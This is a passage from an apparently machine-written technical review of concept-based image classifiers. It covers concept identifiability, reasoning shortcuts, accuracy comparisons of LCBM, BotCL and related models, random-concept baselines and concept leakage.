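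Marconato and colleagues describe alignment as a game in which a person tries to transfer names from their own concepts to the model's. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the model's activations. If turning the "red" knob always changes one activation in a predictable way, and no other knob affects that activation, the person can safely call it "red". With the XOR code, the "red" knob changes both activations and the "square" knob changes only the second. Someone who tried the "square" knob only on blue objects would name the second activation "square" and be wrong about every red object.

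This objection would hold even if every model were identifiable, because a particular user's vocabulary can't be inferred from information about the images. In practice, it is less serious for images of birds and vehicles, which people describe with many of the same words, than for specialised medical images.

### What class labels leave open

Class labels give an unsupervised concept-based model some information about its concepts, but often very little. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but a model can be just as accurate if its concepts record only whether each digit is odd.

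The classifier can also learn the wrong rule. In one version of the task, the training set has no pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. Subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's then gives the right answer for every training pair, which is 0 when the parities match and 1 when an odd digit comes first. For the missing pairs it gives −1, which is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call such solutions joint reasoning shortcuts, because a model can learn unintended concepts and an unintended rule together.

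The number of shortcuts can grow exponentially. In the simpler task of deciding whether one digit is odd, suppose the concept layer gives each digit one of ten codes, and the classifier treats five codes as odd and five as even. Each digit can have any of the five codes with the right parity, so 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, assignments give perfect accuracy. Only 14,400 of them give all ten digits different codes.

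Bortolotti and colleagues prove that some conditions do rule out shortcuts, but in their experiments existing models often failed to meet them, even with several remedies combined. Their analysis covers training that maximises only the likelihood of the labels. LCBM also has to reconstruct the image, so its training encourages it to distinguish a 3 from a 7 even when the label doesn't depend on the difference.

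### Models with guarantees

Other researchers accept the theorem and look for assumptions that make concepts identifiable. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives a general condition. Concepts are identifiable up to trivial recodings if no other recoding is compatible with both the assumed distribution of the concepts and the assumed decoders. For the coloured shapes, all 24 codes are compatible with fair bits, so the assumptions about the decoder would have to exclude the 16 that use XOR.

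Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) present CLAP, a classifier that learns continuous concepts from images and class labels, in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*. They assume that, within each class, the concepts are independent and normally distributed, and that the class affects each concept's variance differently.

A small example shows how this rules out rotations. Suppose two concepts both have a variance of 1 in healthy patients, and variances of 4 and 9 in ill ones. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance of the new variables is half the difference between the original variances. This is 0 for healthy patients but −2.5 for ill ones, so the rotated variables are not independent in ill patients. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at 0 and the rotation would not have been ruled out.

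CLAP uses this information by training two encoders with a shared decoder. One encoder takes the image and its class as input, which makes the concepts identifiable. The other takes only the image, so it can classify new patients. The shared decoder forces both encoders to use the same concepts, and a further penalty removes unnecessary ones. Taeb and colleagues prove that CLAP recovers the true concepts up to order and scale, and that its predictions are as accurate as possible. Besides the assumption about variances, the proof requires unlimited data, a continuous one-to-one decoder and a simple classifier that can make the best possible predictions.

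The researchers tested CLAP on three image datasets with known factors such as shape, size and colour, and created artificial class labels from those factors. It classified more than 99% of images correctly, and changing one concept at a time changed one factor in the decoded images. When they kept only the part of the objective that reconstructs and classifies images, the model still predicted the labels but mixed several factors in one concept. That part has the same three terms as LCBM's objective, so the result suggests that these terms alone don't separate concepts, at least when the concepts are continuous. CLAP also recovered the factors less well when the dataset had only one label.

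On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP found separate concepts that seemed to represent the shapes of the heart and lungs. This example is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem because nobody knows the true concepts for these images.

**Concepts that affect different parts of the image.** Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, prove that discrete concepts can be identifiable from images alone. In their model, an image depends on discrete concepts, such as the shape of a dog's ears, and on continuous details such as lighting. Two of their conditions do most of the work:

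- The function that generates images is invertible, so two different combinations of concepts and details never produce the same image.
- The parts of the image that one concept affects are never a subset of the parts that another affects.

The first condition separates the combinations of concepts. Gradually changing the lighting connects all the images with the same combination, but reaching another combination requires a jump. The second condition then separates the individual concepts.

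It can rule out an XOR code even when the bits are fair. Suppose a is the shape of a dog's ears and b is the shape of its tail. With the code (a, a XOR b), the decoder needs both variables to draw the tail but only a to draw the ears. The second variable therefore affects only the tail, while the first affects both the tail and the ears, which breaks the condition. This doesn't help with colour and shape in the earlier drawings, because those two properties affect the same object.

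Kong and colleagues also require every combination of concept values to be possible. Ten yes-or-no concepts for the ten digits don't meet this requirement, because a handwritten digit can't be both a 3 and a 7. Under their theory, the digit would be a single concept with ten values. They support the theorem with experiments on synthetic data.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that the pattern of links between classes and concepts is identifiable up to reordering. Under its assumptions, any model that fits the data must include all the true links, so penalizing the number of links leaves only the true ones. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) proves identifiability for models with several layers of binary latent variables, under conditions that imply deeper layers are smaller.

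These results show that the sceptics' claim is too strong if it means that nobody can ever identify concepts without labelling them. But the guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check on ordinary photographs, such as whether each bird species affects the variance of every concept differently. They also cover only the recovery of the variables that generated the images, so they don't answer the objection that people may use other concepts.

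### How well LCBM matches human concepts

LCBM has no such guarantee, but De Santis and colleagues could compare its concepts with human ones on the datasets that have labels. For each pair of a learned and a human concept, the F1 score combines precision P, the share of images with the learned concept that also have the human one, and recall R, the share of images with the human concept that also have the learned one:

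F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing of learned and human concepts, and the reported score is the average over the human concepts. Training does not use the labels, but they determine which learned concept counts as "3".

The score can distinguish digits from shortcuts. If a concept is active for every odd digit, its best match might be "3", with a precision of about 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.33. A model with only odd and even concepts would average about the same.

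The table also includes the Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced with CEM. LF-CBM uses CLIP to score written concepts, so unlike LCBM, it has information about the human concepts.

| Dataset | LCBM, F1 | SENN, F1 | LF-CBM, F1 | LCBM, CAS | Best other CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.14 (SENN) |
| MNIST addition | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.27 (SENN) |
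| CIFAR-100 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.17 (BotCL) |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.22 (SENN) |
| CUB-200 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.15 (ProtoPNet) |

De Santis and colleagues write that LCBM's F1 score is up to 0.36 higher than that of the runner-up, which they say is always LF-CBM. But in their results SENN came second on both MNIST tasks, so LCBM's largest lead over the actual runner-up is 0.27. On skin lesions, LF-CBM tied with LCBM. The paper also reports a CAS improvement of more than 0.60 on MNIST addition, but the lead over SENN there is 0.54. LCBM still has an advantage, but it is smaller than the paper claims.

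The parity result is the best evidence against a strong form of the sceptical view. LCBM's labels recorded only whether each digit was odd or even, yet it learned concepts close to the ten digits. It probably learned them from the images. Handwritten digits form ten fairly distinct groups, and a model with ten concepts can reconstruct them well by using one for each group. If the class labels had been the main source, the concepts should have matched the digits better on MNIST addition than on parity, because a sum reveals more about the digits, but the score on addition was lower.

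De Santis and colleagues also gave the model some human information by setting its number of concepts to match the number of human concepts. In an application without concept labels, nobody would know the right number in advance.

The match is much weaker for photographs. On CIFAR-100, where the human concepts are equally sized groups of classes, LCBM's concepts had an average F1 score of 0.60. A concept that covered exactly two groups would score higher, at 0.67 with either one. Some of LCBM's concepts did seem to correspond to single groups, such as flowers and large carnivores. Others represented something a person could recognise but the labels leave out, such as objects on a white background. A concept with a low F1 score therefore differs from the ones the annotators chose, but it may still be meaningful.

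CAS tests the embeddings instead of the yes-or-no values. It groups images whose embeddings for a concept are similar, then measures how far knowing an image's group reduces uncertainty about whether the human concept is present:

homogeneity = 1 − (uncertainty within groups / uncertainty overall)

Suppose half of the birds have white wings, and the birds are split into two equal groups, in which 90% and 10% have white wings. Knowing a bird's group reduces the uncertainty about whether it has white wings from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the homogeneity is 0.53. CAS averages the homogeneity over different numbers of groups and over all concepts.

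CAS favours models with embeddings. LCBM's embeddings can encode more than their concepts, so they could group birds by species, and such groups would score well on any attribute that members of a species share. The F1 scores are therefore better evidence about the concepts. The two measures can differ widely, as with LF-CBM, which has an F1 score of 0.58 on skin lesions but a CAS of 0.01.

### Whether retraining gives the same concepts

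If the data determined the concepts, retraining a model from different random starting weights should produce the same ones. De Santis and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, which set those weights, but report only the average scores and their spread. LCBM's F1 score on MNIST parity had a standard deviation of 0.08, the largest for any model and dataset in the comparison. Runs with different scores can't have learned identical concepts. On the photographs the spread was 0.01 or less, but runs with the same score can still have learned different concepts. A direct test would use the Hungarian algorithm to match the concepts of one run with those of another.

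In the largest experiment on seeds, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models without labels. They combined six methods with six strengths of regularisation, the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and trained every combination with 50 seeds on each of seven datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the other 41%, and differences in seed often led runs with poor settings to score higher than runs with good ones.

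They also found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle well. Neither the reconstruction error nor the ELBO was consistently related to disentanglement. Settings that had worked well on one dataset and measure were at least as good as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials with a randomly chosen dataset and measure. These models had continuous latent variables and no class labels, so the percentages may not carry over to LCBM.

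Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe earlier findings that small changes in the starting weights, the sparsity or the size of the dictionary can produce very different concepts with similar reconstruction errors. This weakens the case for inspecting a large dictionary by hand, because the entries may change the next time someone trains the autoencoder.

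Rocchi and colleagues suggest using human labels as a partial check. They train a concept bottleneck model on labelled concepts, which gives each concept a direction in the backbone's features. They then test whether a sum of a few of the autoencoder's concept vectors, with no negative weights, can reproduce that direction. An autoencoder may find many concepts that the labels lack, but if it can't reproduce any of the expected ones, there is reason to doubt the rest. Agreement was best at intermediate levels of sparsity, which gives designers some guidance on choosing among dictionaries that reconstruct the features equally well.

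## How many concepts are needed to keep accuracy

Eight yes-or-no concepts could give each of 200 bird species its own pattern, so in principle very few concepts might be enough. It is harder to learn patterns that a linear layer can turn into classes and that a person can also interpret.

A linear layer could easily classify the photographs if every photograph of a species gave the same pattern of concepts. For each species, it could give a weight of 1 to the concepts that should be present and −1 to those that should be absent, then add a constant equal to the number that should be absent. Each species' score would then be the number of concepts that match its pattern, and the layer would pick the species with the highest score.

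Eight concepts are too few because models make mistakes. With 200 of the 256 possible patterns assigned to species, getting one concept wrong usually produces another species' pattern. If each concept is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right for only 66% of photographs. With 30 concepts, a designer can choose 200 patterns so that any two differ in at least seven places. The right species is then still the closest match after up to three mistakes, and at the same error rate, 94% of photographs have three or fewer.

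Such patterns would be hard to read, though, because concepts that people recognise give similar species nearly the same pattern. A readable set therefore needs enough concepts to cover the small features that separate similar species, and even a long list may not be enough. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear layer on the yes-or-no labels that people gave the bird photographs. Accuracy was 47.4% with all 312 attributes and 4.0% with the eight that annotators marked most confidently. Noise in the labels is probably part of the reason for the low accuracy.

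BotCL's results on synthetic shapes also show that high accuracy can take more concepts than are needed to hold the relevant information. Five shapes determine all 15 classes, so five perfect concepts would contain everything the classifier needs. But Wang and colleagues got an accuracy of only 0.835 with five concepts, against 0.998 with 15. The five concepts were also harder to interpret, because they covered their matched shapes less reliably (0.618 against 0.925) and were less pure (0.453 against 0.744). A likely cause is that some classes depend on exactly one of two shapes being present.

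BotCL's training tended to fail on every dataset when the number of concepts was large. Wang and colleagues list having to tune this number for each dataset as a limitation, and they suggest that future work might estimate it from the number of classes.

### What "30 concepts" means in LCBM

With 30 concepts, BotCL's classifier receives 30 numbers, while LCBM's can use the 3,840 numbers in its embeddings. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its definitions. The final stage of a concept bottleneck model receives only activations between 0 and 1, while that of a concept embedding model receives richer representations, from which the activations are also computed. LCBM is a concept embedding model, so its number of concepts is a poor measure of how much information reaches the classifier.

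In principle, LCBM could classify with just five meaningless concepts. Suppose each is present in a different fifth of the images. Every concept then has a batch average of 0.2, so a prior of 0.2 adds no penalty, and every image has exactly one active concept. That concept's embedding can hold 128 numbers about the whole image, and LCBM has a separate network for each class to turn them into a score. The result would be an ordinary neural network with a narrow layer. Many of the concepts LCBM actually learns correspond to things people recognise, but its architecture doesn't force it to use many concepts, or good ones. De Santis and colleagues tested different embedding lengths but not different numbers of concepts, so their experiments don't show how many LCBM needs.

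### LCBM's accuracy

The table gives LCBM's accuracy with ResNet-18, in per cent, alongside three rivals and a black box, which is an ordinary network without concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Black box | LCBM | LF-CBM | SENN | BotCL, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST parity | 10 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNIST addition | 10 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
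| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 46.0 | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| CUB-200 | 112 | 68.0 | 60.5 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 51.1 |

LCBM's most impressive result is on Tiny ImageNet, where it uses 30 concepts for 200 classes, matches the black-box model's accuracy and beats the best competing method by almost 15 points. But these classes come from ImageNet, the usual training data for pretrained backbones. If De Santis and colleagues used such a backbone, it had already learned to distinguish the classes, and the concept layer only had to preserve those distinctions.

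The birds are a harder test because the differences between species are small, and LCBM's accuracy on them is 7.4 points below the black box's. De Santis and colleagues' own figures for the birds contradict their claim that the loss of accuracy is "always less than 1-2%". They also name ProtoPNet as the runner-up on Tiny ImageNet, but it scored 39.6%, less than LF-CBM's 43.1%.

On MNIST addition, LCBM beats the black box by two percentage points, but the black box's accuracy of 73.5% is a low baseline. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network that recognised single digits 98.8% of the time. At that rate, a network would get both digits of a pair right about 97.6% of the time.

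De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiments with a vision transformer (ViT) as the backbone. The next table shows how many percentage points each model was behind the black box with the same backbone. A negative number means the model was ahead.

| Model | CIFAR-100, ResNet | CIFAR-100, ViT | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, ViT | CUB-200, ResNet | CUB-200, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
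| LCBM | 1.6 | 1.7 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| LF-CBM | 20.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| SENN | 16.1 | 6.1 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 23.1 | 8.6 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 25.8 | 11.4 | 24.0 | 9.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

With a stronger backbone, LCBM's gap on the bird images almost disappears, and its accuracy rises to 78.1%. The competing models improve even more. BotCL, which uses one number per concept, reaches 64.0% on Tiny ImageNet, higher than LCBM's score with the weaker backbone. A good backbone therefore provides much of the accuracy that seemed to require embeddings, although LCBM still leads the next-best model on Tiny ImageNet by 5.6 points.

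### Why BotCL's reported accuracy varies so much

BotCL with ResNet-18 classified 51.1% of the bird photographs correctly in the experiments of De Santis and colleagues, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 74.0% on the same dataset. Other models have similar discrepancies. The higher figure for LF-CBM is from its own paper, as quoted by Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and the other higher figures are from Wang and colleagues.

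| Model on CUB-200 | Reported elsewhere | De Santis and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 68.0% | 5.1 |
| LF-CBM | 74.3% | 58.8% | 15.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% | 55.8% | 16.7 |
| SENN | 64.2% | 44.8% | 19.4 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0% | 51.1% | 22.9 |

Neither paper on BotCL's results explains the gap, but their training set-ups differ in several ways that could contribute:

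- **Backbone:** LCBM's backbone stays frozen. If De Santis and colleagues also froze it for the rivals, those models couldn't adapt its features to birds. Their black box could, because they trained it end to end, and this would explain why it lost so much less accuracy than the concept-based models.
- **Cropping:** Wang and colleagues used only horizontal flips to vary the training images. De Santis and colleagues also used random crops, which could be as small as 8% of the image. A crop might show only a wing and some sky, yet BotCL's contrastive loss would still push its concepts to match those of every other photograph of the species.
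- **Number of concepts:** BotCL had 50 concepts in its own paper and 112 in the comparison, and Wang and colleagues warn that large numbers can make training fail.
- **Training images:** De Santis and colleagues set aside 10% of the training set to choose the best version of each model.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so LCBM's lead over its rivals has been shown for only one training set-up. On the bird images, BotCL's 74.0% accuracy with 50 numbers is well above LCBM's 60.5% with 112 embeddings, so these results don't show that one number per concept is too little.

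### Similar accuracy with very different concepts

A model can also keep its accuracy by using concepts that aren't in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how often this happens on datasets where people have labelled the concepts in every image. They look at three quantities. Accuracy A is the share of images classified correctly, sparsity S is the average share of concepts that are inactive, and precision P is the average share of active concepts that are really present according to the annotators. Clarity is the harmonic mean of the three:

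Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component. A model with S = 0.84, P = 0.15 and A = 0.83 has an ordinary average of 0.61 but a Clarity of only 0.33. Panousis and Marcos chose the harmonic mean because they think accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

They compared two sources of concept scores for the 312 bird attributes. One is a predictor trained on the human concept labels. The other uses no concept labels and takes CLIP's similarity between the image and the name of each attribute. In both cases, a gate for each concept determines whether its score reaches the classifier, like the switches that Panousis and colleagues used in 2023. The study tested three ways to keep most gates closed:

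- **ℓ1** adds up the gate values, which lie between 0 and 1, and penalises the total.
- **ℓ0** penalises the expected number of gates that are not fully closed. It stretches a relaxed sample from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then cuts off anything outside 0 and 1. A sample of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0.
- **Bernoulli** is the method behind the 2023 switches, again with a prior of 0.0001.

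After training the gates, Panousis and Marcos rounded them to open or closed at various thresholds and retrained the classifier for each threshold. The table shows the version of each model with the highest Clarity on the birds, using a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14). The number of active concepts is the share of open gates multiplied by 312.

| Concept scores | Gates | Accuracy | Active per image | Precision | Clarity |
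|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on concept labels | ℓ1 | 77.3% | 18 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
| Trained on concept labels | ℓ0 | 80.0% | 49 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Trained on concept labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 0.538 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, no concept labels | ℓ1 | 68.8% | 8 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
| CLIP, no concept labels | ℓ0 | 83.2% | 51 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP, no concept labels | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 0.182 | 0.38 |

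The most accurate model, at 83.2%, has the lowest precision, 0.153. That is only slightly better than the 0.106 Panousis and Marcos got when they set the threshold so low that almost every attribute counted as present. The model with the highest Clarity is 5.7 percentage points less accurate, but more than half of its active concepts are correct.

Those two models differ in both their gates and their use of concept labels. Comparing the two Bernoulli models separates these effects better. Their accuracies are only about a point apart, but precision is 0.538 with concept labels and 0.182 without. A reader could therefore hardly tell from accuracy that most of the explanation from the model without labels is wrong. The pattern was similar on SUN, a scene dataset with 102 attributes, where the most accurate model had 65.1% accuracy and a precision of 0.104.

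The learned gates account for most of the accuracy with few concepts. Without them, a model that used the 32 attributes with the highest CLIP scores reached 43.2% accuracy, with a precision of 0.171. The Bernoulli gates raised accuracy to 76.4% with fewer than half as many concepts, while precision hardly changed. The gates chose concepts that were more useful for classification but didn't describe the bird much better.

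The predictor trained on concept labels has no gates, so its classifier can use only the attributes whose predicted probability is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Active per image | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 162 | 81.1% | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 79.3% | 0.352 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 72.4% | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 61.7% | 0.653 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 46.9% | 0.767 |

With about ten concepts per image, the plain threshold gives 46.9% accuracy and a precision of 0.767, while the Bernoulli gates give 77.5% accuracy and a precision of 0.538. So ten concepts can be enough to classify birds fairly well, but in these experiments they weren't the ten that the model detected with the highest confidence.

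Measuring clarity requires human labels for every image and knowing which label each concept stands for. Researchers can't apply it to the unnamed concepts of BotCL or LCBM without first matching them to human ones. The bird labels are also noisy, so some of the "wrong" concepts may be real features that an annotator missed. But this noise affects all six models, so it can't explain why one model has three times the precision of another with nearly the same accuracy.

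### Random concepts that work just as well

A stricter test replaces the concepts with nonsense. If accuracy stays the same, it can't be evidence that the original concepts were meaningful.

Yan and colleagues used CLIP to compare attributes written by GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words. With 512 concepts, the random words classified birds as well as the attributes did. Their accuracy changed little with 256 concepts but fell sharply with 64. They also tried phrases that differed only in colour, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random words in large sets but better in small ones.

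The number 512 matters because this version of CLIP also describes an image with 512 features. Suppose an image has only two features, z₁ and z₂, and two arbitrary concepts measure z₁ + 2z₂ and 3z₁ − z₂. A linear layer can recover z₁ by adding the first concept to twice the second and dividing by 7, and it can recover z₂ similarly, so it loses no information, whatever the concepts are called.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. They consider k random concepts, each a random weighted sum of d backbone features, and ask how closely a linear layer on the concepts can imitate a linear classifier with weights w on the features themselves. The average squared error E(k) satisfies:

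E(k) ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d

E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d

Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, the bound falls by a quarter of its initial value for every 128 random concepts and reaches zero at 512. Kůr and colleagues prove a related result for concepts extracted from a trained network. If the features can be reconstructed exactly from the concepts, the concepts are also complete, whether or not people can interpret them.

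Tapli and colleagues found that a linear model was more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes when its concepts were nonsense words such as "ukwnyhilecetox", and also when they were terms from Roman law. They point out that two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the classifier's accuracy need not depend on which concepts are between them.

### Whether a smaller budget exposes random concepts

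Random concepts did badly in small sets, so limiting the number of concepts should help identify meaningful ones. Yan and colleagues searched a long list of attributes for the best small set. Their method first trains a chosen number of vectors to classify the images while keeping them close to CLIP's text embeddings. It then replaces each vector with the nearest unused attribute.

This worked well on the birds. Accuracy rose from 31.7% with eight attributes to 48.6% with 16 and 60.3% with 32, then levelled off at about 65% with 312. Choosing 32 attributes at random from the same list gave only 40.6%. On CIFAR-100, however, the method's 32 attributes beat a random choice by just two points, 66.3% to 64.3%. Attributes written for ImageNet classes also did as well on the birds as attributes written for birds. Each attribute has a continuous CLIP score, which can carry more information than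 a yes or no, so these results don't show that 32 binary concepts would be enough.

Srivastava and colleagues limit the number of concepts per class instead. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. A model can have hundreds of concepts in total and still have an NEC of 5. The next table compares random concepts with LF-CBM and with their own model, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label concepts in the training images. For each backbone, the first figure is the accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the second is the average accuracy over six NECs from 5 to 30.

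| Concepts | CUB-200, CLIP | CUB-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4% / 40.1% | 68.9% / 73.4% | 41.5% / 62.0% |
| LF-CBM | 31.4% / 52.7% | 53.5% / 69.1% | 60.3% / 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% / 66.0% | 75.8% / 75.8% | 73.2% / 74.0% |

With the CLIP backbone, the limit works as intended, and random concepts are far less accurate than VLG-CBM. With ResNet-18 and an NEC of 5, they are only seven points less accurate than VLG-CBM and much more accurate than LF-CBM. Their 68.9% accuracy is also higher than that of LCBM, and even the black box, in the comparison by De Santis and colleagues. The backbone had probably already learned to separate the species. Tapli and colleagues, for example, used a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these birds in their own experiments. A limit of five concepts per class also leaves a lot of freedom, because there are about 290 billion ways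 to choose five of the 512 random concepts.

VLG-CBM's training labels reveal an image's class even if the concept names mean nothing, because its detector looks only for the concepts on that class's list. A photograph of a crow, for example, can get labels only from the crow list. Limiting the model to very few concepts doesn't fix this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the names with random text but kept the separate lists, and gives examples where the model still predicted the right class from just one or two concepts.

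Tapli and colleagues make the concepts harder to bypass by adding a non-linear step to the network that computes them, so the final layer can no longer simply undo the concept layer. When they replaced relevant concepts with random ones, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell by about 25 points, whereas the linear model was hardly affected. But the non-linear step also made the model less accurate with relevant concepts, at 82.3% compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the backbone's features. Training the model to imitate that classifier raised its accuracy only to 85.5%.

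BotCL and LCBM also have non-linear steps between the backbone and the concepts, so the theorem about random concepts doesn't apply to them directly. They might still be accurate with random concepts, especially LCBM, whose embeddings contain more numbers than the backbone's features. A simple control would be to leave the networks that compute LCBM's embeddings untrained, train only the classifier, and measure the accuracy. De Santis and colleagues report no such test, so it isn't clear how much of LCBM's 57.8% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet depends on training its 30 concepts.

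## Whether predictions rest on the concepts or on information hidden in them

Even when people can recognise a model's concepts, its predictions may depend on other information in the concepts' activations. Suppose a classifier must tell crows from ravens, and its black-wings concept has an activation of 0.83 for every crow and 0.81 for every raven. A person would take both numbers to mean that the bird has black wings, and learn nothing about its species. But a linear layer that multiplies the activation by 100 and subtracts 82 gets 1 for a crow and −1 for a raven, so it can classify every bird correctly. Its predictions would depend on the 0.02 difference in activation rather than on the bird having black wings.

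Ordinary training can easily produce such a difference. When training uses concept labels, an activation of 0.81 instead of 0.83 raises the concept loss by only 0.02. But if the classifier uses the resulting 1 or −1 as its log-odds for "crow", the class loss falls from 0.69, the loss for a pure guess, to 0.31.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers first demonstrated leakage in supervised models in 2021. As *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* recounts, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concepts let a classifier use information about the class, or about other concepts, that the concept labels don't contain. The same year, Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions behind each concept prediction and found that a model could predict a concept accurately from unrelated parts of the image.

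*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Margeloiu and colleagues also compared three ways of training. Joint training fits the concepts and the classifier together, and sequential training fits the concepts first and then trains the classifier on the predicted activations. Both tended to put extra information about the image into the concepts. Independent training, which trains the classifier on human concept labels, worked best. Those labels are all 0 or 1, so the classifier never learns to interpret intermediate values such as 0.83.

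### Measuring leakage against a label

Concept-to-label leakage (CTL) compares a predicted concept ĉ with its human label c. Alshami and colleagues calculate it for each concept and average the results:

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information I is how much the concept reduces that uncertainty. If crows and ravens are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept gives no information about the species, because both have black wings, but the activation identifies the species completely, so CTL is 1. If the activation identified the right species only 90% of the time, CTL would be 0.53. Rounding the activations for both species to 1 would reduce CTL to 0.

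Total leakage can be large even when the average is low. If each of 40 concepts leaked a separate 2% of the information about the class, CTL would be only 0.02, but together the concepts could leak 80%. CTL also misses information that appears only when the classifier combines several concepts.

Alshami and colleagues measured CTL for six supervised models. The three hard models are AR-CBM, which predicts the concepts one at a time so that each prediction can depend on earlier ones, and two versions of SCBM, which models the correlations between concepts. The three soft models are a standard concept bottleneck model, CEM, and MCBM, a newer model designed to keep extra information out of the concepts. The table gives the models' accuracy on the birds and on two datasets whose concepts are parts of objects.

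| Model | Type | CUB-200 | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | hard | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| SCBM, amortized | hard | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| SCBM, global | hard | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| Standard model | soft | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | soft | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| MCBM | soft | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | – | 73% | 77% | 89% |

The hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, and the soft models always had more. Leakage made a large difference on PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts, such as "fish tail" and "car body", for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no value of every concept was right only about 12% of the time. The soft models reached 71% to 75%, so most of their accuracy must come from information beyond the concepts' meanings. Yet 98% to 99% of their concept predictions were correct, so concept accuracy did not reveal the leakage.

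How much accuracy drops with hard concepts therefore depends heavily on whether the concept set is complete. In Park's experiments, switching from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on the birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own model uses binary concepts and reached 72.4% on the birds, about five points more than the soft model. It first estimates which typical combination of concepts an image shows, such as black wings with a black body, and then predicts the individual concepts.

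A prediction can also bypass the evidence without leakage. The usual bird labels give every bird of a species the same list of attributes, so a network could recognise the species first and then output its list. Such a model could have a CTL of zero. Alshami and colleagues tested for this with SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The six models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of the images, which is below chance, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. The hard models did no better overall than the soft ones. Making concepts binary limits the information they can carry, but it doesn't ensure that the model gets them from the right part of the image.

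### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2026) makes the critics' case. The usual training objective requires each concept to be predictable from its representation, but it allows the representation to contain other information too. A layer can therefore predict every concept well without restricting the information that reaches the classifier.

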